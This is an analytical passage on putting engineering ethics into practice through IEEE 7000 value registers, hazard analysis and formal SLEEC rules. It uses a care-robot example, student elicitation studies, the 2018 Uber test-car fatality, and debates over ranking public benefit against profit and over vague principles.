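In the nursing home, someone answering the question about consequences might predict fewer falls and fewer visits from nurses. Someone answering the question about character might ask whether residents will grow less patient with slow human helpers. An engineer answering the question about duty might recall that she objects to deceiving people, and conclude that the robot should not tell a confused resident that it loves her. Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the drafters encourage a further question based on it.

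These questions are prompts, not full applications of the theories. A utilitarian would also weigh the consequences against one another, and Kant's test is whether a principle could hold for everyone, not whether an engineer feels strongly about it. Using the theories this loosely helps because people who disagree about ethics can all answer the questions.

Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to ask the questions before they look at any published list of values. They describe two student groups that analysed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other had read no list but had talked to customers in the shop, and concluded that helpfulness was the system's most important value, because customers could get service on the spot. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence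 that lists bias people, but meeting the customers may have mattered more than avoiding the list. After executives and stakeholders have ranked the values, the team checks them against the law and existing guidelines.

The next step is to define the ethical requirements, and the standard has its own terms for this. A core value is central to a particular system in a particular setting. A value quality is a particular way in which people could experience the core value or see it undermined. A value disposition is a feature of the system that helps or hinders a value. In the fashion shop, the core value was helpfulness, one value quality was quick access to staff, and a value disposition could be a big green help button in the shop's app.

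Stakeholders rarely mention every quality of a value. People worried about a voice assistant may say that nobody should sell their recordings, but few will name the principles of data protection law. The team therefore adds the missing qualities from legal and philosophical sources.

It then writes an ethical value requirement (EVR) for each pair of core value and value quality. An EVR may concern the technology or the organisation. The help button is useless unless the shop employs enough staff to answer it, so one EVR would be about hiring. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of an EVR that requires consent information to be "instantly accessible" and comprehensible to laypeople. This is more definite than "privacy", but a tester would still need to know how many seconds count as instant and which laypeople must understand the information.

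In risk-based design, the team identifies threats that could prevent the system from meeting each EVR. It then chooses a control for each threat, which may be a technical feature or an organisational policy. Where the stakes are especially high, or a regulator demands it, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. The team numbers each link from core value to control in the value register, so that an auditor can trace a feature back to the value it serves.

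In the fifth process, transparency management, the team tells stakeholders what it has decided and why. A "value lead", who knows some moral philosophy and some engineering, guides the whole project, but everyone on the team shares responsibility for ethics. According to the standard, it is easier to apply where top managers are committed to it and allow enough time and money. Their support matters more here than with most standards, because interviews with residents are easy to cut when a project runs late.

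### One chain for the care robot

Suppose that the robot helps residents dress in the morning, and that in interviews several residents say they hate being hurried. A nurse adds that residents soon lose the ability to dress themselves once others do it for them. The team makes independence a core value and fills in its register.

| Link | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Core value | Independence |
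| Value quality | Doing for oneself what one still can |
| EVR | The robot takes over a step of dressing only if the resident asks, or has stopped moving for 30 seconds. It takes over too early in fewer than 5% of steps. |
| Threat | The robot mistakes very slow movement, such as that of a resident with Parkinson's disease, for no movement. |
| Control | The manufacturer trains the motion detector on people who move slowly, and the robot asks "Shall I help?" before it takes over. |
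| Test | Forty residents, ten of them with movement disorders, each complete ten steps. Observers count the steps in which the robot took over too early. It passes with 12 or fewer out of 400. |

The pause and the spoken question are value dispositions once the manufacturer has built them. The pass mark is 12 errors in 400 steps, rather than 20 (5%), because a robot with a true error rate of 5% would make fewer than 20 errors almost half the time by luck. It would make 12 or fewer less than one time in 20. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but ten steps by the same resident tend to be similar, so a careful team would test more residents.

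The average could also hide a failure. If all 12 errors involved residents with movement disorders, whom the control was meant for, the robot would take over too early in 12% of their steps and still pass overall. The team should set a separate limit for these residents.

Another threat is that staff at the home may shorten the 30 seconds to five if the robot is slow and breakfast is at half past eight. The manufacturer could lock the setting, but a better control is probably for the home to start the morning routine earlier, which engineers can't write into the software.

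A different team could reasonably have made other choices at every stage. It might have picked comfort as the core value after talking to residents whose arthritis makes buttons painful. It might have kept independence but defined it as deciding for oneself, so that a resident who chooses her own dress and lets the robot put it on counts as independent. It might have set the wait at 60 seconds, or allowed errors in only 1% of steps. Both teams could conform to IEEE 7000, and an outsider could use the register to see what each had decided and challenge it.

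Commercial products already contain choices like these, often with no register to record them. Spiekermann and Winkler recount that in 2017 Amazon's Alexa responded to "I am so sad" by saying it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." The first answer expresses compassion and the second toughness, and either could be defended.

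The test in the table can show that the robot waits, but not that residents stay independent. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there were no good methods for validating whether a design embodies the values its designers intended. For the robot, a partial solution is to count how many residents can still dress themselves after six months and compare the result with that of a similar home, much as IEEE 7010 recommends for well-being.

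### Do the three questions find more values?

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) provide the fullest evidence on eliciting values in this way. They asked 71 master's students of information systems to plan one of three products. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers who deliver food, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine system that a start-up was developing.

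The students began with a product roadmap, a common business tool for planning a product's features over time. They had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and then listed ideas based on technical trends, competitors and users' needs. Several weeks later, after six hours on the moral theories, they answered the three questions about the same product. Bednar and Spiekermann counted each idea only the first time a participant or team had it.

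| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | New in the ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas involving a value | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Groups of stakeholders | 2.33 | 4.94 |

Technical values such as security and ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% in the ethics task, where about half the ideas concerned individuals. Students wondered whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less brave without it, and whether patients who could always reach a doctor online would become impatient. The question about consequences produced the most new ideas (9.33 on average), followed by the questions about character (5.94) and duty (2.50).

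The large difference in harms may partly reflect the instructions, since only the ethics task asked for harms. The ethics task also always came second, when the students already knew the product well, and it consisted of three rounds of questions. Counting only new ideas kept repetition from inflating the ethics task's total, but it did not remove these advantages. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge the fixed order and urge caution about their statistical comparisons. They also counted ideas without judging how plausible or important each one was.

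A fairer trial would have another group spend the same number of hours on one plain question: whom could this product harm or help, and how? Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the moral theories do more than remind students to think about other people. The students named 44 of their 47 virtues in answer to the virtue question, but no other question asked for virtues.

Spiekermann and Winkler cite an early version of this research to claim that their method detects "10 times more" harm than ordinary development. The students found about ten harms with one task and none with the other, so the results don't support a ratio of ten. A roadmap alone also doesn't represent ordinary development, since many companies review safety and privacy too.

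Bednar and Spiekermann had reported the method's shortcomings in 2022, in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, which analyses the same students' answers. The students often named values already prominent in public debate. More than half of those working on each product named privacy when asked about their own principles, which suggests that some were repeating what they had heard rather than reflecting on their duties. Ideas about individuals outnumbered ideas about society almost five to one. Only about 1% of the value ideas concerned the environment, even though one product was a toy full of electronics.

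That gap matters for the duties in the codes, because a team that relies on the three questions may never write an EVR about energy, waste or hedgehogs if nobody brings them up. The 2022 paper also compares the students' values with the 11 themes that Jobin and colleagues had found in published AI guidelines. The students covered nearly all of them, but missed environmental sustainability for the telemedicine system and transparency for the teddy bear, even though parents would surely want to know what the bear records. Checking the values against a published list would have revealed both omissions, so it seems sensible to do this after the interviews.

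All this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group that wrote IEEE 7000 and has published a textbook on the approach, and Bednar was her doctoral student. The case studies with a telemedicine company and with UNICEF's Yoma platform come from the same group. The results may still be right, and the 2022 paper isn't promotional, but a trial by outsiders with working engineers would be stronger evidence than another by the same team with students. Van de Poel, who writes about this family of methods, saw few good examples of projects that applied one from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the result.

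### What IEEE 7000 leaves to others

IEEE 7000 leaves the ethical choices to the team, so following it does not guarantee an ethical system. The team designing the dressing robot could have chosen speed as its core value, followed every step, and built a robot that bundles residents into their clothes. The standard also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. It leaves the details of health, safety and security to other standards, so the force of the robot's grip, for example, would be set by a safety standard and not by the value register.

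The chain also shows why the standard is a poor fit for general-purpose products. Every figure in the robot's register depended on facts about the nursing home, such as how slowly residents move and when they eat. The maker of a language model that people use for homework, legal advice and company has no comparable facts from which to set figures.

In early 2024, a European public employment service launched a career-advice chatbot built on ChatGPT, which soon drew public criticism. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) used the vocabulary of IEEE 7000 to find out what had gone wrong. From 16,908 conversation sessions over two months, they selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations containing 593 chatbot outputs. They identified nine core values, including truthfulness, and 32 ways the outputs had undermined them. One problem was that the chatbot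 offered users a diverse range of careers while subtly reinforcing gender stereotypes.

A general list of principles might not have revealed that. But the researchers deliberately chose sensitive conversations, so the results don't show how often the chatbot failed its users. Spiekermann was one of the four researchers, so the test wasn't independent. The analysis also came after launch, when jobseekers had already received the bad advice.

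### Starting from hazards

BS 8611 offers a shorter route that begins with harm instead of values. In ordinary machine safety, engineers identify hazards, judge how likely and how serious the harm from each would be, and reduce the risk until it is acceptable. They prefer to change the design, and otherwise rely on safeguards or information for users. BS 8611 extends this reasoning to ethical hazards such as deception or loss of privacy.

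A team using this method for the dressing robot might identify the hazard that residents lose abilities they no longer practise. It would probably judge the harm likely, and serious for someone recovering from a stroke. It might then add the same 30-second pause as the team with the value register, but it could stop once the risk was acceptable. The method would not lead the team to ask whether the robot could help a resident relearn something she had lost, such as tying her shoes. Hazard analysis therefore suits non-maleficence better than beneficence.

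Checking a design against a ready-made list of hazards still has practical advantages. Engineers already know how to do it, and the list does not depend on who attends a workshop. If the teddy bear's designer had used a list that included deception and privacy, they would have had to think about its microphone.

### Rules that software can check

Value registers and hazard lists don't reveal every contradiction between requirements, especially when there are hundreds of requirements. Some researchers therefore write requirements in a formal language called SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. In a SLEEC rule, "when" introduces an event and "then" introduces the system's required response. The writer can add exceptions with "unless" and time limits with "within".

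One such rule for the dressing robot might be that it must not take over while a resident is dressing unless she asks or has stopped moving for 30 seconds. Another might be that it must finish dressing her within five minutes once breakfast is ten minutes away. If she is still slowly doing up her buttons ten minutes before breakfast and hasn't asked for help, the robot can't obey both. Software can search for such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. It can also find rules that the robot could never follow without breaking another.

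In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. They wrote down goals for what the system should do, how it should adapt when circumstances change, and which values it should respect. Their software translated the goals into SLEEC rules and checked them.

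Two of the system's rules could conflict when a patient changed her consent. Suppose a patient who had agreed to full monitoring switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking her outdoors. One rule required the system to stop outdoor tracking once the new consent applied, while the other required it to finish any outdoor tracking it had started. The system could not do both, so it would have become stuck.

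Silva Junior and colleagues then brought together two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the sensor system. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main purpose, and the group accepted this. It agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them. It also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

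The software successfully found a real conflict and showed which rules had caused it, but the settlement is more doubtful. The patient had exercised privacy as control when she withdrew her permission, and the group gave her privacy as secrecy. Van de Poel accepts respecifying a value as a legitimate way to resolve a conflict, but only if the new specification still respects the value. Someone who says "don't track me outdoors" has not asked for anonymous tracking. Silva Junior and colleagues themselves write that resolving such a conflict requires both technical and non-technical stakeholders, yet all three people in this negotiation were technical. A patient in the negotiation might have asked why the manufacturer couldn't build sensors that switch off.

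## How benefit is weighed against function and profit

The engineer who objected to switching off a patient's sensors was defending the system's function. Design teams also have to meet budgets and launch dates, and two IEEE texts differ on what to do when these conflict with doing good. IEEE states in *Ethically Aligned Design* that its principles prioritise benefits to humanity and the natural environment "over commercial and other considerations". According to the ISO/IEC/IEEE text of IEEE 7000, projects that conform to the standard "balance management commitments for time and budget constraints" with long-term values of social responsiveness and accountability.

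Suppose the care-robot team learns a month before launch that residents with hearing loss cannot follow the robot's speech. Adding captions would take ten weeks and cost £60,000. A manager who puts benefit over commercial considerations has to delay the launch, while one who balances the two could either delay it or ship on time and promise captions in the next version.

The texts also treat function differently. IEEE 7000 lists efficiency and effectiveness as values for a team to consider alongside privacy and fairness. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, function presumably falls under "other considerations" and so ranks below benefit. That ranking can't apply to all function, because a robot that doesn't work benefits nobody, and IEEE has a separate principle requiring evidence of effectiveness. The ranking makes more sense for performance beyond what people need, such as a few extra miles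 per hour on a delivery robot.

### Four readings of "priority"

IEEE does not define what it means to prioritise benefit, and there are at least four possibilities:

- Absolute order, which philosophers call lexical because dictionaries order words in the same way. The team compares designs on benefit alone and looks at other scores only to break a tie.
- A constraint. The team rejects any design that treats someone in a forbidden way, whatever the gain, and chooses freely among the rest.
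- A minimum threshold. The team rejects any design that does less than a set amount of good, and chooses freely among the rest.
- A heavier weight. The team adds up all the scores but multiplies the score for benefit.

Suppose a company can build one of three delivery robots. The grocery robot takes shopping to housebound people at cost, but it is so wide that wheelchair users sometimes have to leave the pavement to get past. The pharmacy robot is narrower and delivers prescriptions for a small fee. The meal robot, also narrow, takes restaurant food to office workers who could fetch it themselves. The company scores each design from 0 to 10, and the score for public benefit already accounts for the inconvenience to wheelchair users.

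| Design | Public benefit | Performance | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery robot | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Pharmacy robot | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Meal robot | 4 | 8 | 8 |

| Reading | Rule in this example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute order | Highest benefit | Grocery robot |
| Constraint | Never force wheelchair users off the pavement, then take the highest performance plus profit | Meal robot |
| Threshold | Benefit of at least 6, then the highest performance plus profit | Pharmacy robot |
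| Heavier weight | Benefit counts double | Pharmacy robot (26, against 25 for groceries and 24 for meals) |

Under absolute order, the smallest gain in benefit outweighs any loss of profit. If a redesign would raise the grocery robot's benefit from 9 to 9.1 but bankrupt the company, the company would have to make the change. A defender could reply that a bankrupt company helps nobody, so the score should include everyone it would have helped in later years. That's fair, but then any manager can present profit as a benefit to future customers, and the order no longer restrains managers much.

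The constraint protects wheelchair users but gives the company no reason to prefer prescriptions to lunches. This is a serious defect in the reading, because it turns a duty to do good into a duty to avoid harm.

The choice of design depends on where the threshold is set. At 4, all three designs pass and the meal robot ranks first, but at 8 only the grocery robot passes. A company that sets its own threshold can therefore choose the design it prefers and then pick a threshold to suit it.

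Even when benefit is given a heavier weight, enough profit can outweigh it. If the meal robot improved to 10 on both performance and profit, its total would rise from 24 to 28 and it would beat the pharmacy robot without helping anyone more. The result also depends on the weight chosen, since the meal robot wins if benefit counts once and the grocery robot wins if it counts three times. Somebody has to decide how much profit is worth a point of benefit, because that can't be worked out from the scores.

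A team that distrusts such comparisons might use only how the designs rank on each criterion. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this doesn't work in general. Suppose a design that is better on every criterion must rank higher overall, and the choice between two designs must not depend on a third. With three or more designs, a rule that can combine every possible set of rankings meets both conditions only if one criterion always overrides the others. Arrow was writing about voters, but his proof applies equally to criteria. Absolute order is such a rule, with benefit as the overriding criterion.

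IEEE's phrase "over commercial and other considerations" sounds most like absolute order, but its other wording is milder. "Human beneficence within human rights" suggests a constraint, and calling well-being "a primary success criterion" fits a threshold or a weight. Treating rights as a constraint and benefit as a threshold probably works best. In the example, the constraint rules out the grocery robot and the threshold rules out the meal robot, so the company builds the pharmacy robot. Someone outside the company's sales department would still have to set the threshold, preferably before anyone draws the designs.

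### How IEEE 7000 ranks values

Spiekermann and Winkler report that students who analysed a Viennese start-up's telemedicine platform found 63 values it could promote and 54 ways it could violate values. A team that groups such a list into ten or so core values still can't give them all equal attention, so IEEE 7000 includes a step for ranking them.

Spiekermann and Winkler describe executives and stakeholder representatives ranking the values together by importance to the organisation. ISO/IEC/IEEE assigns this ranking to top management in its overview of the process, but also states that project teams, stakeholder groups and leaders determine a system's values. A nursing-home resident would help set the priorities under the joint approach, but would only give an interview beforehand if top management ranked the values alone.

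Those who rank the values consider seven criteria, which in plainer words are:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own personal principles.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has already announced.
5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
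6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It takes existing ethical guidelines into account.

The second criterion comes from Kant and works like a constraint. Profit isn't named in any of the seven criteria, but it can enter through the one about the business mission. Suppose stakeholders want a delivery robot to put housebound people first, and the company exists to deliver restaurant meals. That ranking would do well on the criterion about society and badly on the one about the business mission, and the list has no rule for which should prevail. A company could reject the ranking and still claim to have considered every criterion.

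The team then checks the ranking against the law and international guidelines. The elderly customers tracked in the fashion shop cared more about helpfulness than privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler explain that the legal check might move privacy above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply. Customers and managers therefore cannot rank a value below what the law requires.

### Whether ranking avoids trade-offs

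Spiekermann and Winkler write that under the method, core values "will not be treated as trade-offs". There is good reason for this, because a company that has decided a customer's privacy is worth £3 will sell it to anyone who offers £4. A team that refuses to set a price has to keep looking for a design that serves both values, and will sometimes find one.

But ranking values doesn't remove the conflicts between them. Suppose a care robot with a sharper camera detects more falls but also shows more of residents undressing. An engineer who ranks safety above privacy still has to decide how sharp the picture should be. If she chooses a slightly blurred image, she has decided how many missed falls to accept for the added privacy. If she always favours safety, she will fit the sharpest camera available, which turns the ranking back into an absolute order.

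Budgets have a similar effect. Suppose a team has ranked ten values and has £500,000 to spend, but meeting the requirements for the top seven uses it all. The team drops the other three without weighing them against the money, so the ranking hides the trade-off in the project plan. The value register can reveal it, since Spiekermann and Winkler want the register to record how the team prioritised value-based features against ordinary ones. They would do better to admit that the method involves trade-offs and to require a reason for each.

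Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, argue that companies should treat the conflict between commercial value and responsibility as a paradox rather than a trade-off, because the two aims always conflict but also depend on each other. A company that deploys AI recklessly gains in the short run but later loses money through penalties and a damaged reputation, while an over-cautious company loses to its competitors. New technology and new laws keep changing the conflict, so any balance a company calculates will always be based on out-of-date conditions.

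They propose four ways to manage the paradox. A company can accept the tension and keep discussing it, alternate between emphasising value and emphasising responsibility, apply stricter controls in some settings than in others, or look for new designs that combine the two aims.

The advice to keep revisiting priorities and to vary controls by setting is sensible. A delivery robot needs more caution outside a school than in a warehouse. Alternating priorities from one period to the next is harder to defend, because if a robot forces a wheelchair user into the road this year, the company's greater concern next year does not help that person.

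The formal argument is weaker. Jafari and colleagues define a paradox partly by the absence of any option with both the highest value and the lowest risk, but that is also true of an ordinary trade-off, such as choosing between a fast car and a cheap one. Their proof that optimising makes the tension grow relies on an equation in which the tension can only increase, so they assume most of what they should prove. A company that accepts the tension would also react late to new conditions. Their formula for the combining strategy maximises value while keeping risk below a limit, which is a standard optimisation problem and close to the constraint reading of priority.

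In Jafari and colleagues' study, 12 experts rated the framework's practical usefulness 5.4 out of 7. The researchers also applied the framework to four organisations, but they acknowledge that the work is mainly conceptual and still needs large-scale testing. The term "paradox" is a useful warning that no ranking stays right forever, but a company that accepts this still has to make specific design decisions, such as how sharp to make the camera.

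### Telemedicine and Yoma

A telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose when it tried the method behind IEEE 7000. Spiekermann and Winkler report that management in such a situation has limited willingness to change the product's purpose. The values exercise could presumably still improve features, such as how the platform asks for consent, but a finding that patients needed a different service would have come too late. They therefore recommend starting in the earliest phases of product design.

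The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people, was more enthusiastic. In an interview after the project, he estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said he would "definitely use it again", especially because it served stakeholders rather than the usual "founder-mentality".

The figure is one person's impression, which he gave to the method's leading advocate. He didn't measure the change against anything, and a different design isn't necessarily better for its users. Yoma also belongs to a children's agency rather than shareholders, so putting stakeholders first probably met less resistance there than it would in most companies.

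Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that applying the method to an existing product often requires a new architecture. A company may have to give up a preferred supplier that won't open its systems to inspection, and build the missing component itself. They also concede that investors must be ready to pay for the good of stakeholders, and that some won't be. So the balance between benefit and profit may be largely settled before the ranking meeting, when the company chooses its investors and its product.

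### The Uber test vehicle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (Fortune, 2018), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later published a detailed account of how Uber had programmed the car to brake.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it switched. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

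Uber had programmed the car that hit Herzberg at 39 mph to wait one second before emergency braking, a delay called "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator during it. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

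A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the pause alone would have made little difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Immediate full braking at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

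Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Accounts of why it was off differ. Fortune, reporting on the investigators' preliminary findings, quoted Uber's aim to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". In the NTSB's final report, both companies gave technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands.

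Uber may have had a commercial reason too. Citing unnamed employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (2018) that staff had switched off emergency braking features partly to impress the chief executive, who was due to take a demonstration ride around April. A car that brakes for every doubtful object gives a jerky ride, and *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out that engineers can smooth it by "just turning down the dial and braking for less".

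But false alarms can also hurt people, for example when a car stops suddenly for a plastic bag. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking. The investigators accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but they objected that Uber had removed other protections as well. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two human operators per car to one, and it rarely checked whether the remaining operator was watching the road. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

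The four readings of priority would have required different things of Uber, if safety stands in for benefit:

- Absolute order would have required every step that made the tests safer before anyone considered smoothness, cost or the date of a demonstration. Uber would have kept the second operator and Volvo's braking, but it might also have had to stay off public roads altogether.
- A constraint against putting bystanders in extra danger for the company's convenience would have forbidden Uber to switch off Volvo's braking without an equally good replacement.
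- A threshold might have required the test car to avoid collisions at least as well as an ordinary Volvo. It would have failed, since the NTSB found it worse in some respects than the system it replaced.
- A heavier weight might have allowed the pause. Suppose the pause prevents 2,000 needless stops that cost £50 each, and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death, which the company values at £2 million. It saves £100,000 and adds an expected loss of £2,000. Even if the company counts that loss ten times over, the pause comes out ahead.

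After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It also phased out the pause, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and put a second operator back in each car. So a safer design was feasible, and a company not allowed to trade safety for a smoother ride would have had to look for it earlier.

The case concerns harm more than benefit. A car shouldn't run people over whether or not its designers have a duty to improve lives, and ordinary safety engineering would have been enough. The case is good evidence for a firm limit on the risks that companies impose on strangers, but much weaker evidence for ranking public benefit above profit when nobody is in danger, and accident reports don't cover products that are safe but do little good.

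### Who may rank values for the public

Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, had no say in how the company weighed false alarms against missed pedestrians. Managers who rank values decide which risks other people will bear. Those people can't vote the managers out, and the managers answer to owners who profit more from some rankings than from others. Critics conclude that managers lack the authority to make these decisions for the public.

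A defender of IEEE 7000 can reply that managers make such decisions anyway. Somebody at Uber had to choose the length of the pause, and under IEEE 7000 the company would at least have consulted people and recorded its reasons. This is a good argument for using the standard, but consulting people and recording reasons doesn't give managers the authority to make these decisions. The legal check helps more because elected legislatures make the law, but it covers only the matters on which they have acted, and Arizona had very few rules for test cars with a person inside.

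Standards committees have a similar problem settling priorities. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), most members of JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act, come from industry. Academics and civil society groups may join, but few do, often because they lack the money or don't know that they can. The European Commission may write its own binding specifications only if the standards process fails.

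Some committees respond by avoiding questions of value. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) links the perceived lack of democratic legitimacy in standards work to the fact that ethics and fundamental rights are confined to non-binding technical reports. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes an ISO/IEC overview of AI ethics that is "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values". This restraint is understandable, but if committees don't rank the values, managers again have to do it.

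*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which draws on web sources from 2018, cites IEEE's Global Initiative as an example of self-regulation. It argues that protecting human rights cannot be left to such efforts, mainly because they aren't binding. *Embodied AI* (2025) defends industry-led standards for robots as a supplement to legislation, because companies have the technical expertise and large international bodies may be too slow. Its proposals include a "black box" that records what a robot sensed in the minutes before an accident.

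Both positions are partly right, because they concern different decisions. Engineers are best qualified to work out how two radars can share a car, but their expertise doesn't settle how much danger a pedestrian should accept so that a passenger can have a smoother ride. A reasonable division would let industry choose the methods and let legislatures, or bodies on which the affected people have real influence, set the limits on risk.

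*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes including civil society organisations in standards work from the outset, with adequate resources and recognition as partners. The proposal is realistic, since trade unions and consumer groups already take part in JTC 21, but it needs funding. These organisations are also unelected, and they may disagree with each other, as a disability charity and a road-safety charity might about delivery robots. Their presence still makes it harder for a committee to overlook wheelchair users.

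### The business case for ethics

Companies would have less need to rank benefit against profit if doing good were profitable. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design for Business* argues that it often is, because ethical practice builds trust, sets a company apart from its competitors and raises employees' morale, and because investors may come to demand it. The paper quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, who wrote in 2019 that "profits and purpose are inextricably linked". Most of the committee behind the paper worked for companies, including Salesforce, Google, IBM and BP, so they knew what persuades executives but also had an interest in the conclusion.

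The paper relies partly on a 2019 survey by the Capgemini Research Institute of 1,580 executives and more than 4,400 consumers. Of the consumers, 41% said they would complain if dealing with a company's AI led to an ethical problem, and 34% said they would stop dealing with the company. These are predictions, and people often threaten to leave a company and then stay. Customers must also notice the problem before they can react. The paper also reports that 41% of senior executives had abandoned an AI system altogether after someone raised an ethical issue, which is a stronger sign of commercial risk.

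The business case works best when the people who benefit are also the people who pay. If trust raised the pharmacy robot's profit score from 6 to 9, a company that cared only about money would build it instead of the meal robot, which scores 8. If the score rose only to 7, the company would build the meal robot. Pedestrians and nursing-home residents usually have even less commercial influence, because they don't buy the robots that affect them.

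IEEE's clause about putting benefit "over commercial and other considerations" makes a difference only when good conduct doesn't pay, and in those cases a company has no business reason to follow it. A company that followed it anyway could lose customers to a less scrupulous rival with lower prices. A law would remove that disadvantage. For example, if a city licensed only delivery robots that also carried prescriptions to housebound people, the rival would bear the same cost.

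## The charge that the principles are too vague

Many critics think a company can put profit first and still claim to follow the codes, because the duty to benefit humanity is so vague that almost any product satisfies it. But people use "vague" for several faults, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Four faults that critics call vagueness

Some words have blurred boundaries, such as "promptly" in the IEEE members' undertaking "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". An engineer's report of leaking batteries is prompt after an hour and late after six months, but no exact day marks the change. Philosophers usually reserve the term "vagueness" for this fault. It is probably the least serious of the four, because it doesn't affect the clear cases and a company can set its own deadline, such as 48 hours.

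Other words have more than one meaning, such as "fair" in ACM's Principle 1.4, which begins "Be fair". Suppose a care robot warns nurses about residents who are likely to fall. In a home with 100 women and 100 men, 50 of the women and 20 of the men will fall this year. The robot flags 80% of the people who will fall and 20% of those who won't, whatever their sex, so it is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal. It flags 50 women, of whom 40 will fall, and 32 men, of whom 16 will fall. Its warnings are therefore right 80% of the time for women but only 50% of the time for men, and nurses may learn to ignore warnings about men. The engineers could make the warnings equally reliable, but the error rates would then differ between the sexes. When two groups fall at different rates, no imperfect predictor can achieve both kinds of equality, so somebody has to choose which one "fair" means.

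A principle can also be too general. Even if everyone agreed on what well-being is, the duty to "contribute to society and to human well-being" would leave open whose well-being, how much of it and by what means. A care robot, a cookbook and a chess program all contribute something to well-being. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought this generality was normal, since principles "prescribe highly unspecified actions" (quoted in Yilma 2025, *From Principles to Process*). He thought their main role was to provide a background for interpreting more definite rules.

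Finally, a code may give no guidance when its principles conflict. IEEE's statement that human and environmental benefit "should not be at odds" doesn't help the designer of a driverless car that improves its owner's life but uses more energy. Duties can conflict even when each is exact. "Reduce falls by 20%" and "record no images in bedrooms" are both easy to check, but a team may be unable to do both.

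### The argument and its authors

The general charge can be put as an argument:

1. A code guides design only if it rules out designs that competent people would otherwise choose.
2. Duties to benefit humanity rule out almost no such designs.
3. No agreed method makes these duties more definite.
4. Therefore duties to benefit humanity cannot guide design.

In 1990, K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made a similar case against "principlism" in medical ethics, a term they coined for reasoning from a few general principles. They had in mind Beauchamp and Childress's four: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. According to Annoni's *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (2026), they regarded the four as merely chapter headings, which group the things a doctor should think about but don't tell her what to do. A doctor who already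 knows that she should tell a patient the truth will find that her decision fits the principle of autonomy. But Clouser and Gert wrote that "when guidance is needed", the principles "are of no use".

Clouser and Gert explained the vagueness by saying that the principles have no theory behind them. *Common Morality as an Alternative to Principlism* (Clouser 1995) contrasts them with the principles of Kant, Mill and Rawls, each of which comes from a unified moral theory. Someone puzzled by Mill's principle of utility can go back to utilitarianism to find out what it requires, but nobody can do that with principles borrowed from theories that contradict one another. Clouser and Gert called the result the "anthology syndrome", in which a doctor reads a little of each theory and picks whichever one suits the case. The same complaint would apply to IEEE 7000, which has separate questions drawn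 from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.

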